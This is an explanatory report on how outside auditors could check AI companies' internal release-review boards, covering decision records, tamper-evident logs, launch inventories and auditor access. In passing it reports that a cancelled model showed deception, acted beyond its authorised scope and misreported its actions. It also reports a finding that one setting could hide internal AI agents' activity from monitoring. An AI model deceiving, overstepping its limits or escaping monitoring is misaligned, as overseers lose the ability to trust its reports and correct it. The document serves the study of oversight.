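# External audits of AI companies' internal safety review boards

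## What internal AI review boards decide and what an outside audit adds

AI companies largely decide for themselves whether a new model or feature is safe enough to release. Many give that decision to an internal review board, which can be a committee or a designated officer with the power to approve releases, set conditions on them or block them on safety grounds. Examples include OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, and the Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI and Microsoft set up jointly. In an external audit, an independent outside party checks the board's work against stated criteria, using evidence that the public cannot see.

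The most visible decision these boards make is whether to launch a new model, but they also decide on changes between launches. A company may let its chatbot remember facts about a user from one conversation to the next, loosen a filter that has been blocking too many harmless medical questions, or exempt a small update from full review because the underlying model has already been through one. These are all product-level safety decisions, meaning decisions to release, change, restrict, exempt or withdraw a particular model, feature or safeguard. Exemptions are probably the hardest for an outsider to notice, because an exempted product has no review of its own.

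### Who decides, and who can overrule them

Much of what outsiders know about these boards comes from frontier safety frameworks, which are companies' policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks, such as AI help with biological weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve of these frameworks for the organisation SaferAI.

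OpenAI describes the most layers of review. Staff send the Safety Advisory Group one report on test results and another on planned protections. The group makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision and can do so without the group's participation. The board of directors' Safety and Security Committee sits above the leadership and can demand reports and reverse a decision. Its head, Zico Kolter, described this power more mildly to Fortune (2025), saying that the committee can "request delays of model releases". Only a record of the committee's work would show whether it reverses decisions or requests delays.

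At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the equivalent reports and decide. They share their decisions with the board of directors and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. The board approves the policy itself but has no dedicated risk committee.

The other three large developers disclose less about who decides. Microsoft gives the authority to designated senior executives. It also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, whose duties Stelling and colleagues found poorly defined. Meta refers to a specific leadership team, and Google DeepMind mentions only "appropriate corporate governance bodies". All three scored 10% or less for oversight by a risk committee of the board, so a reader of their frameworks cannot tell who, if anyone, could overrule the executives.

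Companies publish even less about individual decisions. OpenAI commits to the most disclosure. It says it will release the scope of its testing and its reasoning for the decision, but only for "major deployments", and it does not mention releasing objections that reviewers raised. Anthropic commits to publishing summaries of its evaluations, and Microsoft to publishing a model's capabilities, limitations and risk classification. Meta commits to model documentation, while Google DeepMind makes no commitment to publish evaluation results. Because the frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, they may never apply to a new memory feature or a looser filter.

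### Five kinds of check

People use the word "audit" for several different activities. Four questions help to separate them.

| Check | Who does it? | What does it examine? | Who receives the result? | Who can refuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | A board or officer inside the company | One proposed release or change | The executives who decide | Executives, where company rules let them decide without it |
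| Internal audit | A company unit independent of management | Whether the company's risk controls work, including its review board | The board of directors | The company, by never creating the unit; management should have no veto over a particular audit |
| External evaluation | An outside testing organisation | A model or safeguard | The company, and sometimes the public | The company |
| External audit | An outside auditor | The company's claims, controls or decisions, against stated criteria | Whoever the contract or the law specifies | The company, unless a law or regulator requires the audit |
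| Government inspection | A public authority | Whatever the authority's legal powers cover | The authority | No one, within those powers |

The literature uses these terms more loosely. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, counts the research organisation METR as an auditor because OpenAI and Anthropic have commissioned it to test their models. He notes, however, that METR does not see itself as one. In the table's terms, METR's tests are external evaluations.

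An audit of a company's release decisions can catch problems that a test of its model misses. Suppose a company hires an outside laboratory to test whether a new model would help someone build a biological weapon. In two weeks of testing, the laboratory finds that the safeguards block nearly every dangerous request, and it publishes an accurate report. Meanwhile, a product team behind schedule asks to skip the review of a second version, which has a looser filter and is meant for business customers. The head of the review board objects in writing, but an executive grants the exemption anyway. The testers never saw the second version and had no reason to ask about it. An auditor of the decision would have started with a list of everything the company shipped and asked for the approval behind each item.

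Schedule pressure of this sort is plausible, and test scores alone would not reveal it. In 2024, some members of OpenAI's safety team felt pushed to hurry a new testing protocol for the model GPT-4o to meet a May launch date, according to three anonymous sources in an account carried by the Sun Journal. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

### The Deployment Safety Board and GPT-4

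A long dispute about GPT-4, the model OpenAI launched in March 2023, centres on the joint board of OpenAI and Microsoft. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told its directors in winter 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the board had approved only one. The allegation concerns what Altman told the directors and does not establish that the other two enhancements reached users without approval.

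The best-supported claim in the dispute is that Microsoft released a model in India without approval. It tested GPT-4 there in its search engine, Bing, without the joint board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam Online's summary of a New Yorker investigation. Tasha McCauley, another director, heard of the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Microsoft's account has changed. In a statement to Semafor, the company said that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with "earlier models". A spokesperson then told the New York Times that the India tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had.

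A further claim, about the later model GPT-4 Turbo, came up in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. The lawyer asked an expert witness to assume this was true, so the witness's disapproval is not evidence that it happened. McCauley, however, testified that Altman had wrongly said that OpenAI's legal department had told him the model did not need review by the internal safety board. She also said of Altman's dealings with the directors more generally, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

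Altman denies the charge of dishonesty. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, according to California Insider, and he said that he felt bad about the "misunderstandings". Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* reports that Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Toner and McCauley left, said a review by the law firm WilmerHale rejected the idea that any AI safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. But the lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict does not settle how many of the three enhancements the joint board had approved. The denials are too general to settle it either.

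A dated approval for each enhancement would quickly show whether the joint board had approved it. The directors were entitled to ask for such records, yet Toner learned the truth only later. Outside testers were even less able to find out. OpenAI had commissioned METR to evaluate GPT-4 and had recruited a "red team" of outsiders to look for dangerous behaviour. In Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, one member of that team recalls about 30 participants, only half of them engaged. A larger, more engaged red team would have learned more about the model, but it still would not have learned what the joint board had approved.

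### A release that OpenAI stopped

In the second case, by contrast, OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised scope and the other about reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

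OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra was presumably expensive. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the company had been releasing models very quickly, and Astra was expected to be a major improvement, especially at tasks done without human help. The episode is therefore evidence that a company's internal process can stop a commercially important launch.

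OpenAI's decision not to release Astra is weaker evidence that the review process works reliably. An auditor would want to know whether the Safety Advisory Group, the leadership or the directors' committee made the decision, and whether anyone argued for release. The auditor would also ask when OpenAI set the "bar" that Astra missed, because a company that sets its standard after seeing the results can pass or fail any model it likes. Cancelled launches make the news, but outsiders can't tell when reviewers approved a launch they should have stopped, so the auditor would also need to examine a sample of the board's approvals.

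### The case for internal audit, and what companies have promised

In the GPT-4 dispute, the directors depended on the chief executive to tell them how his company's releases were being reviewed. Internal audit exists to remove that kind of dependence. Schuett explains its role using the Three Lines Model, a way of dividing responsibility for risk that is especially common in finance. The first line is the people who build and sell the product and are responsible for its risks. The second line advises, monitors and challenges them. Internal audit, the third line, takes no part in operations and reports to the board of directors on whether the other two are doing their jobs.

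An AI review board's place in this scheme is not always clear. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer belongs to the first line or the second. In either case, someone who approves releases cannot also provide independent assurance about how the company approves them.

Schuett argues that internal auditors could find risk practices that do not work, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger and offer whistleblowers someone to approach. He also concedes that internal audit slows things down, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on whether the auditors can recognise a bad practice. Internal auditors report to the directors, so their work can correct what the directors believe, but it informs the public only if the company publishes it.

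In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) distinguish audits of the model, of the surrounding technical systems and of governance. Technical systems include access controls and monitoring, while governance includes safety committees, release gates and the power to override them. They judge, without having measured it, that governance audits are the cheapest, cause the least friction with launches and go out of date most slowly. If so, current practice seems odd, because developers already pay for outside tests of models, which are more expensive, yet Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance extends to governance or to compliance with the companies' own frameworks. Major models appear roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would reach some decisions long after users had the product.

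Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored zero on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest on it, at 50%, because its framework falls under the company's general internal audit, although it was unclear whether those auditors would assess the AI risks or only check that staff had followed procedure.

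Companies scored somewhat higher on external audit. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, scored 90% for committing to annual outside audits of its compliance. Anthropic scored 75% for a roughly annual outside review, which it limits to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that the right people received the right reports without assessing whether they should have approved the model. OpenAI scored 50% for outside checks of its security and safeguards, not of its adherence to the framework. None of the twelve companies committed to letting outside evaluators report independently and without suppression.

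These scores are for documents, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less in practice than it promises, and that other assessors might have marked some answers differently. The documents also change. During the study, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and Google DeepMind changed a firm commitment to update its safety cases (its written arguments that a model is acceptably safe) to something it "may" do. Neither gave a clear justification. Anthropic issued a third version of its policy, which removed its promise to pause unilaterally, and published its reasons at length. Its arrangements may now differ in other ways from those described above. Anyone checking a release against the company's own rules first needs to establish which version was in force on the day of the decision.

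## The records that make a release decision checkable

An auditor can establish which rules applied on the day of a decision, what the tests showed, what objections were raised and who approved the launch only if someone kept the records. Together these records make up the decision file, which covers one review from the first submission to any later changes. Many organisations that deploy language models do not keep such an orderly file. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that they often cannot reconstruct which version was live or who approved it, because the information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

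Ojewale and colleagues propose a single chronological record that links technical events, such as a training run or a deployment, to the human decisions about them. In their open-source prototype, staff can log an approval, a waiver or an attestation (a formal statement, such as one that testing is complete) alongside the technical events. The prototype suggests the software is easy to add. They leave to later research whether such records would change how people behave.

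### One decision, from trigger to follow-up

Suppose a company's chatbot refuses too many harmless questions about medicines, and a product team wants to loosen the filter. The file should open with the rule that sends this change to the internal review board. If someone decides the change is too small for review, the file should record that person's name, the date and the rule that allows the exemption.

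The next record is the submission, which should describe the change precisely. "A looser medical filter" is too vague to approve, because the chatbot's answers also depend on the model and the company's standing instructions. Ojewale and colleagues recommend versioning all of these, so that each change is linked to a date and a person. The team should also specify which users and countries will get the new filter. Otherwise, an approval for a trial with adults in one country can end up being treated as an approval for everybody.

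Test results need the same precision, including the questions that testers used, the version they tested and the gaps they knew about. Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors use cryptography to check that the company deployed the same model it evaluated. The usual tool is a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. If anything in the file changes, the hash changes too. Matching hashes show that the two models are identical, but the auditor has to compare the filter and the instructions separately.

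The file also needs the risk criteria in force at the time of the decision. For example, the company's rules might allow the new filter to let through at most 2% of dangerous test questions, and the filter might let through 3%. The auditor can see the breach if the file contains the 2% limit, dated before the test. A date helps less when the criterion is vague. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, point out that OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, described its risk thresholds as "speculative". When the official rule is that vague, the file should include the working definition that reviewers used.

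Gomez and colleagues want auditors to read unredacted committee minutes and look for launches that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns or dissent. This requires the records to include what the objector argued and how the board answered, not just the vote count. An overruled objection is not in itself evidence of a bad decision, since a board that let every objector block a launch would release very little.

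The sign-off should name the person who approved the change, the authority they used and exactly what they approved. Approval may come with conditions. Here the board might release the filter to 5% of users for two weeks and require a daily check of flagged conversations, with a named owner for each task. If an executive overrules the board, the override needs a separate entry with reasons. Ojewale and colleagues call such departures "risk waivers" and limit them in time or scope, which should stop an exception for one launch from becoming normal practice. At OpenAI, where leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, such an entry might be the only sign that the group took no part.

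The final part of the file dates from after the launch and is probably the easiest to neglect. Proof that the company met the conditions should come from its systems, not from a manager's assurance. It should consist of rollout logs showing that the filter stayed at 5% for two weeks and dated results from the daily checks. Homewood and colleagues show how a company can divide a broad commitment, such as keeping its safety case accurate after launch, into controls that a reviewer marks yes or no. Their examples include two named monitors, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. Such controls are quick to check but easy to meet superficially, since people can hold a meeting without discussing anything of substance.

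Approvals also go out of date. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that an audit's conclusions should lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. The same rule would suit approvals. For example, permission to use a looser filter with one model should not automatically cover that model's replacement.

### Protecting the file against later editing

A reason someone wrote down before a launch is better evidence than one they composed after something went wrong, so an auditor needs a way to tell them apart. A date an employee types in proves little, and a timestamp from the company's own computers is only somewhat better. The prototype Ojewale and colleagues built also links its entries in a hash chain. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so anyone who alters an old approval breaks the chain from that point on.

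A hash chain alone does not reveal whether entries have been removed from its end. *PerceptFence* (2026) describes a prototype that controls what an AI assistant can see during screen sharing, and its log uses such a chain. The check on that log detects edits and reordering, but it passes an empty log or one whose last entries are missing. Ojewale and colleagues are therefore too optimistic in suggesting that an auditor can rule out missing entries by replaying the chain. A company in full control of a simple chain could also alter an old entry and recompute every hash after it.

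The remedy is to involve an outsider, such as the external timestamping services that Ojewale and colleagues mention as an option. If the company deposits its latest hash with such a service every week, it cannot shorten or rewrite the earlier history without creating a mismatch, and the deposit does not disclose the entries' contents. Companies would not have to invent much. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) notes that tamper-evident logs predate current AI systems, and that Certificate Transparency, a public system for logging the certificates websites use to prove their identity, already standardises signed commitments of this sort.

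A hash cannot reveal an approval that nobody recorded. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) contrasts ordinary logs, which contain whatever developers chose to write, with audit records, whose completeness should be "a property of the architecture, not of developer diligence". To apply this to release decisions, a company could set its deployment software to block any release without a valid approval number. Engineers would still need a way to bypass this check for urgent repairs, and the software should automatically record each bypass.

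Companies also delete data on a schedule. Gomez and colleagues give a made-up but realistic audit finding in which routine deletion removed the key data from an incident before the investigation began. *Traccia* (2026) describes a governance platform for AI systems that partly solves this problem by keeping approvals and rejections in a separate database, which the routine deletion of raw logs does not touch. The evidence behind a decision may still be lost. If the file cites test transcripts that no longer exist, an auditor can confirm that the board approved the filter but not what the board saw. Keeping all the raw logs is not a good solution either, because they may contain users' conversations. Ojewale and colleagues prefer keeping descriptive data instead of raw text where possible, and logging who looks at the records.

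### What an auditor can conclude from the files

An auditor with a year of decision files can ask three questions, each of which needs a different kind of proof: whether the process was well designed, whether people followed it throughout the year, and whether the board's conclusions were reasonable given the evidence.

An auditor can assess most of the review process's design from documents alone. The auditor reads the company's policy and checks whether every way of changing a filter leads to a review, whether the reviewers have the power to refuse, and whether a manager can exempt their own project. If a manager can, the design is faulty even if nobody has done so yet.

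To check whether people followed the process, an auditor tests operating effectiveness, meaning whether a control worked in practice over a period. Because one well-kept file can't show this, the auditor has to review many, much as financial auditors do when they attest to a company's financial controls. The auditor looks for approvals dated after the launch, missing test results and waivers that expired without anyone noticing. Good written procedures don't guarantee that staff will follow them. Gomez and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where audits found that staff had systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

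Complete records can settle most of this second question. A signature doesn't prove that the reviewer read the submission. If a reviewer approved a 200-page submission four minutes after receiving it, the auditor would need to interview the reviewer. A breach of procedure also doesn't prove that anyone was harmed. *AS 2315*, a sampling standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed American companies, notes that a payment with no evidence of approval may still have been properly authorised. Likewise, an unreviewed change to a chatbot may be safe, but the missing review shows that the company's control failed on that occasion.

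The most contested question is whether the board's conclusion was reasonable. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews, which assess whether a company follows its safety framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks. They cover only compliance reviews. Judging a single approval falls between the two, because the auditor has to decide whether the board applied the company's rules sensibly to the evidence it had.

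Financial auditors do make judgements of this kind, but they have a firmer basis for them. A company's accounts contain many estimates, such as how much of the money it has lent will never be repaid. Under the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 14*, if the evidence supports a range of reasonable estimates and the company's figure falls outside it, the auditor treats the difference between that figure and the nearest reasonable one as an error. Nobody can yet set a comparable range for the added risk of a looser medical filter. Two competent experts could read the same file and disagree about the launch, and an auditor who already knows how it turned out will find it hard to judge the decision fairly. A company could also complain that the auditor had become a second review board, with the power to criticise launches but no responsibility for the product.

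The argument for having auditors judge the decision itself is that a company could otherwise pass every audit by keeping excellent records while approving dangerous products. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria where needed, and to compare a company's practices with the best in the industry as well as with its own policies. A narrower review seems workable now, in which an auditor checks whether the board's reasons address the worst test result, whether that result exceeded the company's own limit, and whether the board answered the main objection. These checks can show that a decision was badly reasoned, but not that it was right, because the file contains only the tests the company chose to run.

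### Why the launch inventory matters more than the minutes

Even accurate, detailed board minutes can omit every product that never reached the board. To find those products, an auditor needs the launch inventory, which is a complete list of releases and material changes, including those nobody reviewed.

Financial auditors have the same problem with transactions missing from the accounts. According to the PCAOB, an auditor cannot detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and has to sample from a source that includes them. To find sales that a company left out of its books, for example, the auditor can start with shipping documents. An auditor can run the same kind of check, known as a completeness test, on an AI company by starting from everything it released.

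An invented example shows how much the starting list matters. A company made 400 launches in a year, and 20 of them, or 5%, skipped review. An auditor picks launches at random from the full list and looks for the decision file behind each. If p is the share of launches that skipped review, each pick misses them with probability 1 − p. A sample of n launches therefore finds at least one bypass with a probability of about

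1 − (1 − p)^n

If 5% of launches skipped review, a sample of ten gives the auditor a 40% chance of finding a bypass, and a sample of 59 gives a 95% chance. If 1% skipped review, the auditor needs 299 launches for the same 95% chance. The formula slightly overstates the sample needed because it treats the list as endless. On a real list, each reviewed launch the auditor picks leaves fewer reviewed launches, so the next pick is more likely to be a bypass. The exact chance of missing all 20 bypasses in a list of 400 launches is 380/400 × 379/399 × 378/398 and so on, with one fraction for each launch in the sample.

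| List the auditor samples from | Bypasses on the list | Sample for a 95% chance, by the formula | Exact sample for this list |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 launches | 20 | 59 | 55 |
| All 400 launches | 4 | 299 | 211 |
| The board's own list of 380 reviewed launches | 0 | No sample is large enough | No sample is large enough |

The last row is the most important. An auditor who reads all 380 of the board's files, almost seven times the work of reading 55, will find no bypasses, because launches that bypassed the board aren't in its files. The report could truthfully state that every launch the auditor examined had been through review, but that statement would be badly misleading.

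Even if the auditor samples 55 of the 400 launches on the full list and finds no bypass, there could easily be a dozen among the 400, though the result is good evidence against 20 or more. For tests of financial controls, the PCAOB suggests that an auditor who wants a high degree of assurance from the sample might tolerate a failure rate of 5% or less. That seems too lenient for major AI releases, since one unreviewed model could matter more than 19 unreviewed menu changes. The PCAOB also tells auditors to individually examine any items for which they cannot accept the risk of sampling. An auditor of release decisions could therefore examine every new model and every exemption, and sample only the smaller changes.

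An auditor with reliable lists of launches and files may not need to sample to find missing files. A computer can match 400 launches against 380 files in seconds and list the 20 launches without a file. The auditor can then use sampling for the slower work of reading, for instance to check whether a file with the right product name covers the version that users received.

The hard part is getting a reliable inventory of launches. If the review board's staff compile it from their calendar, it will leave out any launch the board missed. An auditor would do better to build it from the deployment system and then compare it with app-store versions, release notes and customer contracts. The auditor also needs to check how the company defines a launch, because a team can bundle 30 filter changes into one "update" that appears as a single entry. Outsiders can't see some of the changes a company makes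 on its own servers, so the auditor depends on access to internal logs to find them.

### Candour, lawsuits and compelled disclosure

Companies have a serious objection to keeping files this thorough. Reviewers who expect an outsider to read their words may become more cautious. Staff could also move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record, in which case the audit would have made the record worse. Homewood and colleagues list several reasons why employees might hold back from outside reviewers, including fear of retaliation, pay that depends on the company's success and worry about breaching confidentiality agreements. A written warning that the company ignored would also help anyone suing it, and a review showing that the company knew of a potential harm and did not respond properly may help to establish negligence.

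Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, warn that a company that shares board minutes and incident reports with evaluators may later be legally compelled to disclose them. They cite a case in which a federal court ordered Capital One, an American bank, to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. They add that while outside assessments remain voluntary, companies have an incentive to keep their files closed, because opening them creates a legal risk that more secretive competitors avoid.

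This objection is weaker than it may seem. Courts can often compel a company to produce its internal documents whether or not an auditor has read them, so much of the risk comes from writing the warning down at all. The same argument would count against any written safety review. Audits could also make people either more or less candid. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management, and a reviewer who objected to a launch may be glad to have proof of it. The evidence on both sides comes from other industries, so how an AI company's review board would react is still a guess.

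One response is to record structured reasons instead of transcripts. The file would contain the proposal, the evidence, each serious objection with the board's answer, and any conditions the board set, but not who said what. Research-ethics boards keep similar minutes, and Facebook's documented product reviews are another precedent. The drawback is that whoever writes the summary can soften an objection or leave it out. Letting objectors write their own entries would help, as would private interviews with the auditor. But a summary cannot show how hard an executive pushed for approval, and a court can demand it just as it can demand a transcript.

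Another option is to have a law firm conduct the review. Homewood and colleagues note that attorney-client privilege can then protect sensitive communications and findings in many jurisdictions. This encourages candour but limits publicity, because a company that publishes privileged findings, or passes them to an outsider, may lose the protection. Privilege also generally covers legal advice and not the underlying facts, so an ordinary launch approval does not become privileged just because a lawyer was present. And according to Homewood and colleagues, law firms probably lack the expertise to evaluate advanced AI. Charnock and colleagues suggest simpler precautions. Evaluators could promise to notify the company of any demand for its records and ask the court for a protective order, which limits who may see them. These measures can reduce the damage from disclosure but do not prevent disclosure.

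The most complete protection would be a law that keeps audit records confidential and bars their use in lawsuits. A legislature would have to pass it, and it could deprive people injured by a product of the evidence they need to prove it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want legal protection for good-faith auditing that avoids "a liability gap". One option is to protect the auditor's notes and report but leave the company's original files open to the courts, so that a company could not keep a damaging memo out of court by showing it to an auditor. Executives would still have some reason to worry about what their reviewers write.

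The objection about candour applies mainly to records of reviewers' arguments and reasons. It applies much less to the launch inventory, approval dates, hashes of the tested and deployed models, and rollout logs, because these don't contain anyone's opinion. A company that is afraid to show outsiders its reviewers' debates could still let an auditor check whether each launch was reviewed.

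## Access to documents, staff and systems

An auditor needs to read the decision file, but even a complete file contains only what somebody wrote down. To learn the rest, the auditor has to question the people involved and inspect the company's technical systems. Charnock and colleagues treat documents, staff and systems as three channels of evidence. They discuss embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a company, and focus on the risks of companies' internal use of AI. An audit of release decisions can use the same channels.

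A hypothetical case shows what access to documents, staff and systems each adds to an audit. A team wants to loosen its chatbot's medical filter, and a tester finds that the new version lets through far too many dangerous questions in Spanish. The tester mentions this in a chat thread, but the team submits only the English results to the review board, which approves the change. Six months later, an auditor asks whether the team left a known risk out of its submission.

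### Documents

The auditor would probably start with the decision file, because reading usually takes less work than interviewing or testing. The file would contain no Spanish results, which is suspicious for a product with Spanish-speaking users. But the auditor couldn't tell from the file whether anyone at the company had such results.

Documents reveal more the closer they are to daily work. Homewood and colleagues distinguish structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, from procedural ones, such as internal reports, approval emails and request tickets. Structural sources show how a company intends to govern itself. A reviewer with only those could confirm that the review board exists and met on a given date, but might be unable to trace how it handled a particular filter change. Homewood and colleagues rate the confidentiality of both board minutes and approval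 emails as "medium", so a company willing to show its minutes has no obvious reason to withhold the emails. Tickets and logs are harder to share because they can contain personal data or trade secrets that someone has to remove first.

Auditors also collect written representations, which are signed statements from managers confirming facts about the company. These are weak evidence about a disputed launch because they come from the people whose decision is in question. They are useful mainly because a manager who would stay silent about an omission may hesitate to sign a false statement about it.

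Lawyers and other staff have to spend time preparing documents, and sharing minutes creates the litigation risk discussed earlier. More fundamentally, the company chooses what to hand over. An auditor can reduce this problem by asking for a full index and selecting files from it. Brundage and colleagues also recommend randomly sampling logs and comparing the company's public documents with its private ones.

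### Staff, meetings and internal messages

Interviews can give the auditor information that nobody wrote down. The auditor could ask the tester who else knew about the Spanish results, and ask whoever wrote the submission why they were missing. An auditor who spoke only to the head of the review board would mostly hear the official account. Homewood and colleagues list senior executives, the owners of particular processes and ordinary staff as separate interview sources, because executives can explain how a control should work while staff know how it works on a busy day.

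Interviews require fairly little from the company, but staff forget things and may protect themselves or their colleagues. Anonymous surveys can help, and it can also help if the company explains clearly what its confidentiality agreements allow staff to tell an auditor. Interviews also give the company less control over what is disclosed, and an employee may reveal a trade secret by accident.

A walkthrough relies less on memory than an interview does. The auditor follows a piece of work from start to finish and notes each step and who is responsible for it. In a release audit, a product manager could take a harmless change through the approval process while the auditor watches. If Spanish tests are missing and the approval form has no field for results in other languages, the cause may be the form rather than the team.

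Auditors can also sit in on the review board's meetings. Charnock and colleagues expect this to reveal how a company actually makes deployment decisions and whether it follows its written process. An observer could see whether the board questions the evidence or approves items with little discussion, and whether people stop objecting once an executive has spoken. Meeting minutes rarely record this behavior. The auditor should stay silent to remain independent.

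An auditor who attends board meetings can't see how the board reached earlier decisions. People may also behave better in front of an observer, or settle the difficult questions before the meeting starts. The auditor could compare the meetings with the minutes of earlier ones and look into any sudden increase in the number of questions asked.

Internal messages are often the best evidence of what people knew at the time. In the filter case, the chat thread shows that the tester had reported the problem before the team submitted its work. Messages are also probably the evidence a company will least want to share. Homewood and colleagues rate message threads as highly confidential, above minutes and attendance at meetings. Charnock and colleagues point out that a single channel can mix safety discussions with personal information and business strategy, which makes access hard to limit.

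A targeted search is a reasonable compromise. The auditor could ask for messages that mention the new filter, from the people who worked on it, between the first test and the launch. The company's lawyers would remove private material and list what they removed. For very sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system summarise or analyse it without showing it to the auditor. That could work for counting how often staff raised concerns. It is riskier for a question that may depend on one message, since a summary can easily leave that message out.

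### Technical systems

For an audit of a release decision, three systems are often more useful than the AI models themselves: the deployment system, which records what the company shipped and when; the database of test results; and the tools for monitoring the product after launch. In the filter case, the database could show that someone ran the Spanish tests two weeks before the submission. If it also logs who opens each result, it could show that the submission's author had looked at the Spanish ones.

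Direct access to systems matters most when a board's approval depends on a safeguard. Suppose the board approves a launch because a monitoring system is expected to catch dangerous conversations. Documents can describe the monitor and staff can vouch for it, but the auditor has to send test conversations through the live system to find out whether it works. METR found at Anthropic that changing a single setting could remove the activity of internal AI agents from monitoring altogether. It called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

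System access also helps auditors avoid two mistakes that Brundage and colleagues describe. One is to examine a company's best-known product and miss a riskier version, such as a model adapted for a particular customer. The other is to test one configuration and assume that users have the same one.

Technical records rarely include the reasons for a decision. For example, a log can show that an executive approved a launch at 16:02, but not why. Giving auditors access to systems also takes up engineers' and security staff's time, and live tests can set off false alarms or disrupt real work. Companies can reduce the disruption by tagging the auditor's test traffic. Auditors can answer most questions about past decisions by reading records, without using live systems.

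Charnock and colleagues conclude that no single channel is likely to be sufficient, and the filter case supports this. The file shows that the board never received the Spanish results, the database shows that they existed, and the chat thread shows that at least one person was worried. Together, these records suggest concealment. In interviews, however, the team explains that the tests used an old version and that it fixed the problem before the submission. The auditor then has to check the database for a later Spanish test. If there is one and the filter passed, the team was careless about its paperwork but did not hide a risk that still existed. If there isn't one, the auditor has only the team's word that the problem was fixed.

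### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for describing how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels measure the auditor's certainty, so an audit could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. The table mainly covers the parts of each level that are relevant to release decisions. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the cost estimates are very uncertain.

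| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model; management's signed statements; interviews about reporting lines; a little non-public information about related decisions | Can find glaring problems, but relies heavily on the company's word and can't detect gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
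| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the workings of key systems; decision records, release checklists and escalation logs; interviews across safety, security, policy and product teams | Rests mainly on direct evidence and can detect negligence in the areas examined, but not sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any decision; all relevant staff; continuous access to internal messages about safety and security | Conclusions are highly likely to be true; can detect most concealment, but not extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
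| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams with full access; short-notice inspections; tamper-evident logs and checks on the hardware itself | Should withstand determined, well-funded attempts to cheat, except by wholly new methods | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as "the peak of current practices in AI". They recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI in general, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They expected AAL-2 to become practical in the first half of 2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if companies and funders soon invested heavily in the methods needed. METR has since worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI with closer access to some internal systems than AAL-1 involves, but only briefly and on narrow subjects.

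AAL-2 is the first level that properly examines safety decision-making. An AAL-1 auditor may learn something about the decisions behind a particular model, but mostly from the company's account of them. At AAL-2, auditors read the decision records and interview staff to compare practice with policy. In Brundage and colleagues' example of an AAL-2 finding, the auditor "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". At AAL-3, auditors review major decisions as the company makes them, including exceptions to its safety rules.

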